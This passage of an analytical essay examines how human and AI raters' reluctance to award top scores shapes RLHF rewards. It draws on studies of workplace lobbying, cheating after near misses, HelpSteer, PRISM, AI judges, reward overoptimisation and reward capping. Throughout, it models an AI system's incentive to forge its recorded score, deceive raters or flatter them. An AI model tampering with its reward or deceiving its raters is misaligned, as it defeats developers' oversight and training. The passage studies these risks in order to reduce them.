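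Bol also found that both biases were stronger when information about an employee was hard to gather and when the manager and employee had a close relationship. Annotators can face the first condition too. A rater who lacks the time to check a long proof or a large program may give excellent work a middling score, and improving the work further will not close the gap to the top score.

### Lobbying the person who decides

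Employees can also try to change the decision itself. In the late 1980s, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed "influence activities", the time and effort people spend trying to sway decisions such as pay and promotion. An employee will lobby if the expected gain is greater than the value she places on her time and effort. If a promotion is worth $10,000 to her and a month of flattery raises her chance of getting it by 5 percentage points, her expected gain is $500.

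A company can respond by narrowing the pay gap between the two jobs or by giving the manager less discretion, for instance by promoting whoever has worked there longest. But a smaller gap also reduces the reward for good work, and a strict seniority rule ignores information about who would do the job best.

Developers face the same trade-off. Halving every difference in reward has the same effect as doubling beta, which greatly weakens the incentive to bypass raters. But an honest improvement of the same size loses just as much of its advantage. Giving excellent work the top score avoids this problem because it removes the gain from influencing raters without reducing the gain from improving the work.

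Caps on top scores also leave room for influence. Filippas and colleagues note that the US Army lets senior raters mark no more than half of the officers they evaluate as "most qualified". Under this rule, some officers miss the top rating however good they all are. The American Accounting Association's summary of *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* describes a company with a forced distribution, which requires supervisors to spread their ratings across set categories. Employees who had worked with their supervisor for longer still received higher subjective ratings, and those with a larger age difference from their supervisor received lower ones. The link with time worked together is weak evidence of lobbying, because long acquaintance may give employees more opportunity to win favour but also gives supervisors more opportunity to notice good work.

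Filippas and colleagues similarly note that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private scores mattered once the labour market published them. Pressure from freelancers could then explain some of the rise that the researchers attribute to employers' guilt.

### Cheating after a near miss

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on people who fall just short of a target. The researchers gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds of a word game, in which they made as many words as possible from seven letters. They told 57 students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words per round. The other 53 had the same goal and could keep $2 for every round in which they met it. Only the top tenth of performances in a pilot study had reached nine words.

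The students then checked their own words with a dictionary and reported whether they had made at least nine in each round. Those in the paid group took their winnings from an envelope of cash. They put their workbooks and their reports in separate sealed boxes, and the experimenters left the room, so cheating seemed undetectable. But the researchers could match each report to its workbook, because each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round.

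| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated in at least one round | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of missed rounds overstated | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Overstated after making eight words | 15% (4 of 27) | 34% (10 of 29) | 48% (16 of 33) |

Students with a goal overstated their results significantly more often than those without one, whether or not money was involved. Adding the $2 made no significant further difference. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because students with goals made far more mistakes in their own favour than to their disadvantage.

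Students with a goal were most likely to cheat when they were one word short. Twenty-two students cheated in some rounds and admitted to missing the goal in others. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly.

The gap in reward was the same in every missed round. A student with eight words and a student with four both earned nothing if honest and could take $2 by lying. The result therefore doesn't show that a smaller gap in reward leads to more cheating, which would contradict the theory. The size of the lie did vary, and Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that small lies are easier to justify to oneself and that a near miss is more painful to admit.

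A trained system could show a similar pattern without having feelings about near misses. An answer that is almost right needs only a small false claim to look perfect. The starting model may already make small false claims more often than large ones, and a rater is less likely to notice the small ones. Both factors would favour cheating after a near miss, even if every successful lie earned the same reward.

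Schweitzer and colleagues cite the American retailer Sears, which set difficult goals for its car-repair advisers in the early 1990s. California regulators found that its repair shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. Sears's chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur". Customers could not easily judge which repairs their cars needed, much as a rater may be unable to check an AI system's answer.

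People also have reasons not to cheat that a training program does not supply. A freelancer who deceives a client may lose future work, and an employee who has earned a decent bonus may not think a little more money is worth the risk. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* proposes, however, that a series of hard goals leads people to cheat by wearing down their self-control. This process has no clear equivalent in a model that starts every task afresh.

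Conscience probably did the most to limit overclaiming in the word game. Each paid student could have taken all $14 with no apparent risk. On average, they met the goal in 24% of rounds and claimed to have met it in 33%, so they were entitled to about $3.40 and claimed about $4.70. Only one student took money, a single dollar, for a round without claiming to have met the goal. About 70% of the paid students never overstated their results.

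If a developer trained an AI system on the same payments, a false claim would earn as much as a true one. Each time a false claim earned the $2, training would make false claims more common. Any tendency to avoid lying in the starting model would last only as long as the KL penalty, or some other part of the training, preserved it.

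## How annotators of AI answers use the top of the scale

Paid raters of AI answers give the top score quite often, and more often when the answers improve, which is a reason to doubt that most of them refuse to give it. But the published score distributions mostly describe models from 2020 to 2024, which were much weaker than current ones, so they are better evidence about raters' habits than about how much higher today's systems could score.

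### Perfect scores for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) hired people to judge short summaries of Reddit posts and reported that these labelers had "a high bar for giving perfect overall scores". The labelers rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on a seven-point scale. They gave an overall 7 to 20% of summaries from a model trained only on example summaries, 23% of summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and 45% of summaries from a model of the same size trained with RLHF.

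Raising the share of summaries rated 7 from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds of a 7 by about 3.3. If every labeler had refused on principle to give a 7, neither model would have received any. Labelers therefore seem mostly to have applied a high standard that better summaries could meet. The totals don't show whether a few labelers never gave a 7, or how many of the other 55% of summaries deserved one.

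Besides quality, the RLHF model had the advantage of having learned from labelers' comparisons what they liked. For example, it wrote longer summaries, and its lead over the human-written ones shrank by about 5 percentage points after Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length. The labelers' standards may have come partly from the researchers, who gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. By the end, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

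The seven-point scores were for evaluation, and the training used comparisons. If a developer did train on such scores, in groups of eight answers that each had an independent 45% chance of a 7, about 99% of groups would contain at least one honest 7. In those groups, an answer that got a 7 by tampering could only tie with the best honest answer. If each answer had a 20% chance of a 7, about 83% of groups would contain an honest 7. In practice, answers to the same prompt probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower both percentages.

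### Headroom on one attribute and little on another

The same annotators can score answers well below the top of the scale for helpfulness but close to it for coherence. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States score 37,120 answers from an Nvidia language model. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators and published scores for 21,362 answers, mostly from newer models. Both used a scale from 0 to 4.

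| Attribute | Mean, 2023 | Smallest possible share of 4s, 2023 | Mean, 2024 | Smallest possible share of 4s, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 9% | 2.87 | 31% |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 13% | 2.96 | 38% |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 39% | 3.64 | 69% |

The smallest possible shares are original calculations from the published means and standard deviations, and they assume that every score is a whole number. For a score of x, the product x(x − 3) equals 4 when x is 4, and it is zero or negative for every lower score. The average of this product across all the answers is

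standard deviation² + mean² − 3 × mean

In 2024, helpfulness scores had a standard deviation of 1.27 and an average product of 1.23. Only 4s have a positive product, and each contributes 4, so at least 1.23 / 4, or 31%, of the scores must have been 4s.

These annotators clearly had no general aversion to the top score. At least 69% of the 2024 coherence scores were 4s, even though the guidelines reserve a 4 for answers that are "Perfectly Coherent and Clear". A 4 for helpfulness requires only an "extremely helpful" answer that fits the spirit of the request. The word "perfect" may discourage some raters from giving top scores, as it seems to have done with the students who rated their teachers in Rivera and Tilcsik's study, but it didn't stop these annotators.

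Coherence is easier to achieve than helpfulness. To be helpful, an answer has to be coherent and also get the facts right, cover what the user needs and follow instructions about format, so it can lose a point in many more ways. One example in the 2023 guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that only copies the first sentence of the passage gets 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence.

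A high average also makes the scores less informative, which is known as a ceiling effect. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to nearly all the newer answers being coherent.

The datasets also score complexity and verbosity, but a top score on these doesn't indicate quality. A 4 for verbosity means that the answer is particularly long or wordy. The average verbosity score of 2.0 in 2024 therefore doesn't leave room for a higher reward, unless a developer mistakenly rewards high verbosity.

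### Guidelines and examples as anchors

A scoring guide can lead annotators to withhold the top score or to give it more freely, depending on how it defines the score just below. Both versions of the HelpSteer guidelines define a helpfulness score of 3 as "mostly helpful", with "still some room for improvement". An annotator who believes that every answer has room for improvement could follow this definition faithfully and never give a 4, the top score.

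Worked examples can correct that reading by showing which answers earn a 4. In the blue-light example, Wang and colleagues give two quite different summaries a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, although neither is remarkable. Another example, in the 2024 guidelines, uses a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, despite full marks for correctness and coherence.

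That missing point is part of the earnable gap, because a system can get it by giving the shorter answer. Without the example, a developer who saw a correct, coherent answer scored 3 might have blamed a reluctant rater. The 2023 annotators also took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Annotators with this much practice have less reason to rely on their own idea of a perfect answer.

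In the 2023 project, annotators scored each answer independently. In the 2024 project, they scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues found led to better-calibrated scores. The standard deviation of helpfulness scores rose from 0.98 to 1.27, while the mean hardly changed. Seeing a weaker answer next to a strong one may have made annotators more willing to use both ends of the scale. But the 2024 project also drew its answers from a wider range of models and people, and its prompts came mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, so the change in procedure may not be the cause of the wider spread.

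At least three people scored each answer in 2024, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. The project kept the three scores that agreed most closely and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Across all its checks, it discarded about half of all annotations. This filtering would reduce the influence of a single annotator who never gives a 4. But if most annotators share her reluctance, the filter will keep their scores and may discard those of the few willing to give a 4.

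### A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect"

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants had no rating guidelines and scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it from them so that the numbers wouldn't influence later ratings.

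Many participants were willing to call an answer perfect. Scores spike at 1, 50 and 100, with a smooth distribution in between, and the same pattern appears within demographic groups. Kirk and colleagues attribute the spikes partly to the interface. A participant who never touched the slider recorded a 50. Someone who liked an answer may have pushed the slider all the way to the right because that was easier than deciding where to stop. A 100 may therefore mean less than a 5 that an annotator chose from a list of definitions.

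In the first turn of a conversation, most participants' scores centred on the middle of the scale or slightly above, and most participants used a wide range. Later scores were higher and closer together. The software continued each conversation with whichever model the participant had rated highest, so participants were then comparing two similar answers from a model they already liked. The higher scores therefore don't show that participants became more generous.

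Raters also differ in where on the slider they put an answer of a given quality. One remedy is to normalise the scores by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If one rater gives three answers 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 20, 50 and 80, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This makes raters comparable if they saw equally good answers, but it hides the difference between a harsh rater and one who happened to see weak answers.

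Normalising can also increase the reward from a forged score. If a system enters a 100 for each of these participants, and the developer normalises it using the means and standard deviations of their earlier scores, the forged score becomes 3 for the first participant and about 1.7 for the second. The first participant uses a narrow band of the slider, so normalising stretches the unused space above it. Correcting for compressed ratings in this way makes good answers easier to distinguish, but it also increases the reward for tampering.

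More recent ratings on the same kind of slider are still far from the top. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants for *PRISM-X* to rate whole conversations with four models. Average ratings ranged from 52 for a model that received only the participant's demographic details to 65 for one fine-tuned on that participant's earlier ratings. The models were based on Llama systems with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of the time, so the 35 points between the highest average and the top of the scale could easily reflect weak answers.

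A higher rating did not always mean a better answer. Another AI model had scored the answers on a ten-point scale for specificity and for sycophancy, meaning flattery and easy agreement. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, and an extra point of specificity with one 4.88 points higher. The fine-tuned models were about half a point more sycophantic than the others. If the relationship is causal, this raised their ratings by roughly one point on the slider, while their greater specificity raised them by about two.

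People who think of themselves as teachers may be even more generous. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable Robots*, had people train a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative rewards. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards, even early in training when the robot was still doing badly. Positive feedback need not be the maximum, so this doesn't rule out a reluctance to give top scores. But it suggests that someone who wants to encourage a system may reward poor work, in which case the system loses less if it tries to bypass her and fails.

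### Telling reluctance from weak answers

The published averages cannot separate strict annotators from weak answers. A developer who wants to do so has to collect the data differently.

The most direct way to test whether an annotator will give the top score is to include answers that deserve it under the developer's own guidelines. Suppose a developer mixes 30 such answers into an annotator's work and she gives none of them the top score. If she had even a 10% chance of giving it to each one, this would happen only about 4% of the time. The test works well for yes-or-no questions, where everyone can agree that "No" is a complete answer. It is harder to apply to essays or advice, where the annotator may see a flaw that the developer missed. An annotator who gives "No" the top score may still refuse to give it to any essay.

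Repeating items can show whether a rating is stable. If an annotator gives the same answer a 3 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon, the 3 was not a fixed ceiling and may have reflected her mood or what she had just read. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating items across sessions to find ratings with no stable opinion behind them, along with rewording equivalent questions and randomising their order. They argue that annotators, like people answering surveys, often respond when they have no real view, especially when they judge values or unfamiliar situations.

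Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PRISM and PluriHarms, another dataset of human judgements, and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shift in mean ratings is about as large as the difference between the best and worst averages reported in PRISM-X. An average about 13 points below the top score could therefore come from careless or arbitrary ratings as well as from reluctance to give top scores.

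Even careful people sometimes contradict themselves within a few minutes. The PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the four models at the end of each conversation task, and they ranked the model they had rated highest first only 69% of the time.

Consistency checks would not catch an annotator who always withholds the top score, because her ratings would be consistent. They would also miss an annotator who interprets the criterion differently from others. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An annotator who wants emotional support might give every dry but correct answer a 3. She would give top scores if the system wrote more warmly, so the points she withholds belong to the earnable gap, although the developer may not want the system to close it.

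Rasch analysis can separate annotators' severity from the quality of what they rate when they rate some of the same items. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, built for this purpose, has ratings of 50,070 comments by 11,143 people, including a reference set of 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each. According to *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), the raters do not have to agree, but each must apply her own standard consistently.

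The HelpSteer2 filter can remove an annotator for disagreeing with others even if she is consistent, whereas a Rasch model would keep her scores and correct for her severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) cites recent work by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that uses this kind of model to correct human labels in AI development. But raters can agree reliably on a biased judgement, so if every annotator avoids the top of the scale, only testing them on answers of known quality would reveal it.

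### AI judges that replace human raters

AI judges differ from one another in how harshly they score much more than trained people do. Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average. The other 11 models were all harsher, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below the reference. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that did not identify their raters, so it is uncertain exactly how far each model was from a fair human standard, but this does not affect the 219-point range between the models.

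Two trained people scored every essay in four sets of English essays, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. All 11 AI judges in this part of the study gave lower scores than those people on every set. Averaged across the sets, the judges' scores were lower by 12% to 31% of the scale. The judges' ranking from lenient to harsh changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the English scoring instructions, so a judge's severity depends partly on its prompt.

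Developers often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human ones, but correlation doesn't measure how harshly a judge scores. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, but Llama scored 40 points below the human average and Claude 189 below. Students wrote those essays, and no similar audit of scores for AI answers is available, but developers who rely on correlation could overlook the same difference there.

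Updating a judge to a new version can also shift its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If a developer made this change in the middle of training, the system's scores for honest work might fall even though the work was as good as before. As with a harsher human rater, the gain from tampering would grow, but the gain from deception might not. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1 and the beta of 0.05 used earlier, the drop becomes 0.133, which multiplies the odds of tampering by about 14 if tampering always succeeds.

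Some judges also compress the scale. On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. An essay can land in the top fifth because a person scored it too generously, and a second judge would then score it lower even if that judge didn't avoid high scores.

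To remove this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the AI judges' scores with the other rater's. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges still became harsher relative to the other rater as quality rose. The third set showed no such pattern, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, a set of long narrative essays. AI judges therefore do not always give good and excellent work similar scores, and a developer would have to test whether they do on a particular task.

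A judge's thresholds for moving from one score to the next can also be out of order. *Rating the Raters* found this in nine language models' ratings of comments from the hate speech corpus, on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale has a threshold of 1 for choosing a 4 over a 3, but only 0 for choosing a 5 over a 4. At a quality of 0.5, a 3 and a 5 are equally likely, and each is 1.65 times as likely as a 4. As the work improves, this judge tends to jump straight from 3 to 5, so a system trained on its scores could gain two points from a slight improvement or a slight exaggeration.

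The models' answers to the question about violence had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, so agreement did not reveal that the question's thresholds were out of order. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly less willing to move up to a more hateful category. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of doing so fell by nearly half. The top category here is an accusation rather than praise, so these results can't show how freely the same models would give an AI answer full marks.

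Asking a model to imitate a particular person doesn't reliably reproduce that person's judgements. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and real conversations. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings matched 69% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings were much closer to the human ones when combined across participants. A developer could therefore use such a model to estimate which system people prefer overall, but not to find out which individuals withhold top scores.

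Severity is easier to correct than these other habits. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how harsh each judge was, then added that amount to its other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge, originally failed 56% of all essays in the sample despite the human reference passing them. The correction reduced that share to 10%, but the share that Nova Lite passed and the human reference failed rose from 1% to 16%.

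Whether the correction reduces the incentive to tamper depends on when a system can interfere. Suppose a harsh judge gives honest work 750 and the developer adds 189, making 939. A system that writes 1,000 into the final record now gains 61 points instead of 250. If it can change the judge's score before the developer adds the 189, the forged 1,000 becomes 1,189 and the system still gains 250, unless the developer caps the corrected score at 1,000.

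## Training experiments with harsh, coarse and capped rewards

Excellent answers can average below the top score even if every rater is willing to give it. Suppose three people score each answer from 1 to 5, and each gives excellent answers a 5 in 60% of cases and a 4 in the rest. If they decide independently, all three give a 5 in 21.6% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A developer who averages the three scores will record less than 5 for the other 78.4% of excellent answers, and the overall average for excellent answers will be 4.6. Using the middle score instead would give 64.8% of all excellent answers a 5.

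### How rating habits pass into a reward model

A regression reward model, which learns to predict the scores themselves, will learn to score excellent answers at 4.6. It can't predict which of them will get three 5s, so its best prediction for each is their average. A forged 5 then gains 0.4 points over excellent honest work. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the earlier beta of 0.05, this gap multiplies the odds of tampering by about 7 if tampering always succeeds. A gap can therefore remain even when annotators often give top scores, as those for HelpSteer2 did. If one of the three raters never gives a 5, the average falls to 4.4 and the multiplier rises to about 20.

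Unusual answers can still score above 5, because the reward model's output has no upper limit. For example, if longer answers tended to get higher scores in the training data, the reward model might give a twenty-paragraph answer a 6, and training searches for answers like this.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no top score, so a reward model trained on comparisons never stops rewarding improvement, however generous the raters are. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the example of two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between them. But their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with a beta of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. With a beta of 0.05, it would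 multiply them by about 10²⁰.

### Harsh and coarse ratings in machine translation

Harsh scoring harms honest learning surprisingly little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained systems to translate TED talks from German and Chinese into English. The systems first learned from example translations, then translated new sentences and received a single score for each attempt instead of a correct translation.

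The raters were simulated. A program scored each translation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a human translation, a measure called BLEU, and then distorted the score to imitate a human habit. For harsh and generous raters, the distortion was

recorded score = s^ρ

where s is the original score. When ρ is above 1 the rater is harsh, and when it is below 1 the rater is generous. With ρ = 2, a translation worth 0.6 gets 0.36. With ρ = 4, it gets 0.13, and one worth 0.3 gets only 0.008.

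Without distortion, one round of this training raised the average score by 2.8 points out of 100 for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues tried seven values of ρ from 0.25 to 4, and at most of them the systems kept at least 90% of the gain. Only the harshest rater, with ρ = 4, reduced the gain substantially, by up to 35%. The systems probably kept most of the gain because the distortion never changes the order of the scores, so a better translation still earns a higher reward.

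Random variation did more harm, reducing the gain by about 30% when the simulated scores varied as much as those of real crowdworkers. Coarse scoring mattered less. Rounding scores to six or more levels didn't change the gain, and even rounding to two, like thumbs up and thumbs down, left an improvement of at least a point.

These simulated raters were harsh, but all of them would have given a perfect translation the full score of 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Few translations came anywhere near that score, so the experiment provides little evidence about the top of the scale. The systems also had no way to raise their scores except by changing their translations.

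The results still matter for tampering because they suggest that a developer could overlook a large gap between the recorded score and the maximum. With ρ = 4, a German translation with the typical starting score of 0.38 is recorded as 0.02, which raises the headroom from 0.62 to 0.98. The system keeps improving, only somewhat more slowly, so the developer could not tell from its translations that a forged score had become worth much more.

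A follow-up, *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh, 2020), used simulated ratings to choose among eight finished translation systems, one sentence at a time. Skewed scores made the final translations worse under two of the three selection methods, by 1.9 and 3.7 BLEU points, and slightly better under the third. Naradowsky and colleagues describe their skewed rater as a harsh critic with a skew of 0.25. In the 2017 formula, however, an exponent of 0.25 would raise a score of 0.3 to 0.74, which is generous, so it is unclear whether this experiment tested harshness.

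### When a higher score stops meaning better work

A system can game a reward model even if nobody withholds a top score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to score pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy.

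The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score, using d for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

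Here a measures how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and b measures how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting value when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the second d, so the score declines more gradually.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

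Methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Of the three ways of bypassing a rater, this is closest to deception. The language model earns extra reward by finding answers that an imitation of the rater mistakenly scores highly. Persuading raters to give more 5s would not correct the imitation's mistakes.

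More ratings would, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much real improvement a set of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and

largest real gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pN)))

N is the number of comparisons, p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If p is one in 1,000, the real gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons, and only 4.2 with ten times as many. In experiments where a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the rater, a curve of this general shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

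Under the formula, once K exceeds the logarithm (6.4 in the smaller example), letting the system move further from its starting point cannot raise the limit on real quality, though the proxy score may keep rising. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

### Capping the reward

If very high proxy scores are mostly errors, a developer can cap the reward so that those scores bring no extra benefit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with such a cap. Under a cap of 5, for example, an answer that the reward model scored 9 received the same reward as one it scored 5. Lower caps led to less gaming of the reward model and more answers that an independent AI judge preferred.

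They also tested smoother limits. Their own method subtracts a reference answer's score from the new answer's score, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 0 gives 0.5, a lead of 4 gives 0.982 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. With a beta of 0.05, increasing the lead from 4 to 6 makes an answer about 1.4 times as likely. With raw scores, the same increase makes it about 10¹⁷ times as likely.

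The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
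| Bradley–Terry probability | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limit rose with the running average of the system's own scores. As the system found higher-scoring answers, the average and the limit both went up, so the limit did not stop it from pursuing even higher scores.

The third row is a method from Wang and colleagues. It rewards improvement almost fully below a reference score and hardly at all above it. In the example of answers that win 99% and 99.9% of the time, it makes the better one only 1.01 times as likely, rather than 10 times. The method was more successful in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, where it reduced two shortcuts that the raw reward had encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Unlike the Bradley–Terry probability, this reward has no lower limit, which may be why it did worse in the later test.

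Choosing the reference is much like choosing how good an answer must be to get a 5. Wang and colleagues point out that if the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor. If it is too high, the limit has no effect. For helpfulness, they generated 64 answers to each prompt and set the reference at about the 85th percentile of the answers' scores.

A developer who monitors training closely would benefit less than the figures in the table suggest. Fu and colleagues report that their method did little to improve the best version of the model from each run. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. One of the four models they later tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even with raw scores. The method also made less difference under GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO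 having no critic, a second model that predicts rewards and can become unstable when scores are extreme. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the differences that the cap had shrunk.

When a rater never scores above 4, honest work can earn at most 4, but a forged 5 still earns 5. A developer can close this gap by capping the reward at 4, so that the forged 5 also counts as a 4. The cap does no harm if no rater ever gives a 5, but if some do, it erases the distinction they were making between good and superb answers. It protects only against tampering that happens before the developer applies it.

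### Errors among the best answers

Erasing that distinction can be expensive, because training depends heavily on how the reward model ranks the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove this for an idealised case. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model gives out the same evenly spread scores but may give them to the wrong answers. After training with a KL penalty,

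average true quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/beta) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/beta) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the reward model scores u. The exponential is the same one that governs the odds of bypassing. It gives high scores far more weight than low ones, so a mistake about an answer with a high score matters most.

With a beta of 0.1, a perfect reward model produces an average quality of 0.90. If the reward model ranks the worst half of the answers in reverse order, the average still rounds to 0.90. If it ranks the best half in reverse order, the average drops to 0.60.

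Zhang and colleagues calculated many such cases. When the reward model got the top of the ranking wrong, the results looked acceptable while the system stayed close to its starting point, then collapsed as it moved away, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the reward model ranked only the best 10% correctly, training soon came close to the best possible result.

This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants raters to give more top scores. The table shows original calculations for four ways of scoring, under the same assumptions and with a beta of 0.1. In each, scores rise evenly with quality until they reach the highest score in use. The last column assumes that a tampered answer always receives a 1.

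| Highest score and who gets it | Average true quality of honest answers after training | Odds of tampering multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, only for the very best answer | 0.87 | 91 |
| 1, only for the very best answer | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1, for the best 10% | 0.88 | 5.3 |
| 1, for the best half | 0.72 | 1.8 |

The first row describes a reluctant rater who gives the best work a 4 out of 5. Her reluctance barely affects the quality of honest answers, as in the translation experiment, but it makes tampering about nine times more attractive than if she used the whole scale. Giving full marks to the best 10% of answers roughly halves the remaining incentive to tamper and slightly lowers quality. Giving them to the best half reduces the incentive further, but the system then has no reason to prefer a superb answer to one that is just above average.

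The best policy in this example is to give full marks to excellent work and grade the rest by quality. How much work should count as excellent depends on how likely tampering is. If the system cannot access its own scores, the last column hardly matters and the developer should favour finer distinctions.

### Checklists as a way to define full marks

Rubric-based training can make the top score both attainable and precise by spelling out what it requires. Each prompt has its own checklist, an AI judge decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is usually the weighted share of satisfied items. An answer that satisfies every item gets the top score, so the judge's idea of perfection should matter less.

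A checklist can still fail to separate the best answers if several satisfy every item. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write checklists and then improve them by comparing pairs of strong answers and adding items that distinguished the two. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned.

They used the checklists to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons when trained with the original checklists and 34.4% when trained with checklists refined on four varied pairs of strong answers. On finance questions, the refined checklists raised its win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, quality also began to fall later with the refined checklists. GPT-4.1 both wrote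 the checklists and judged the comparisons, which could favour the refined versions, but scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians.

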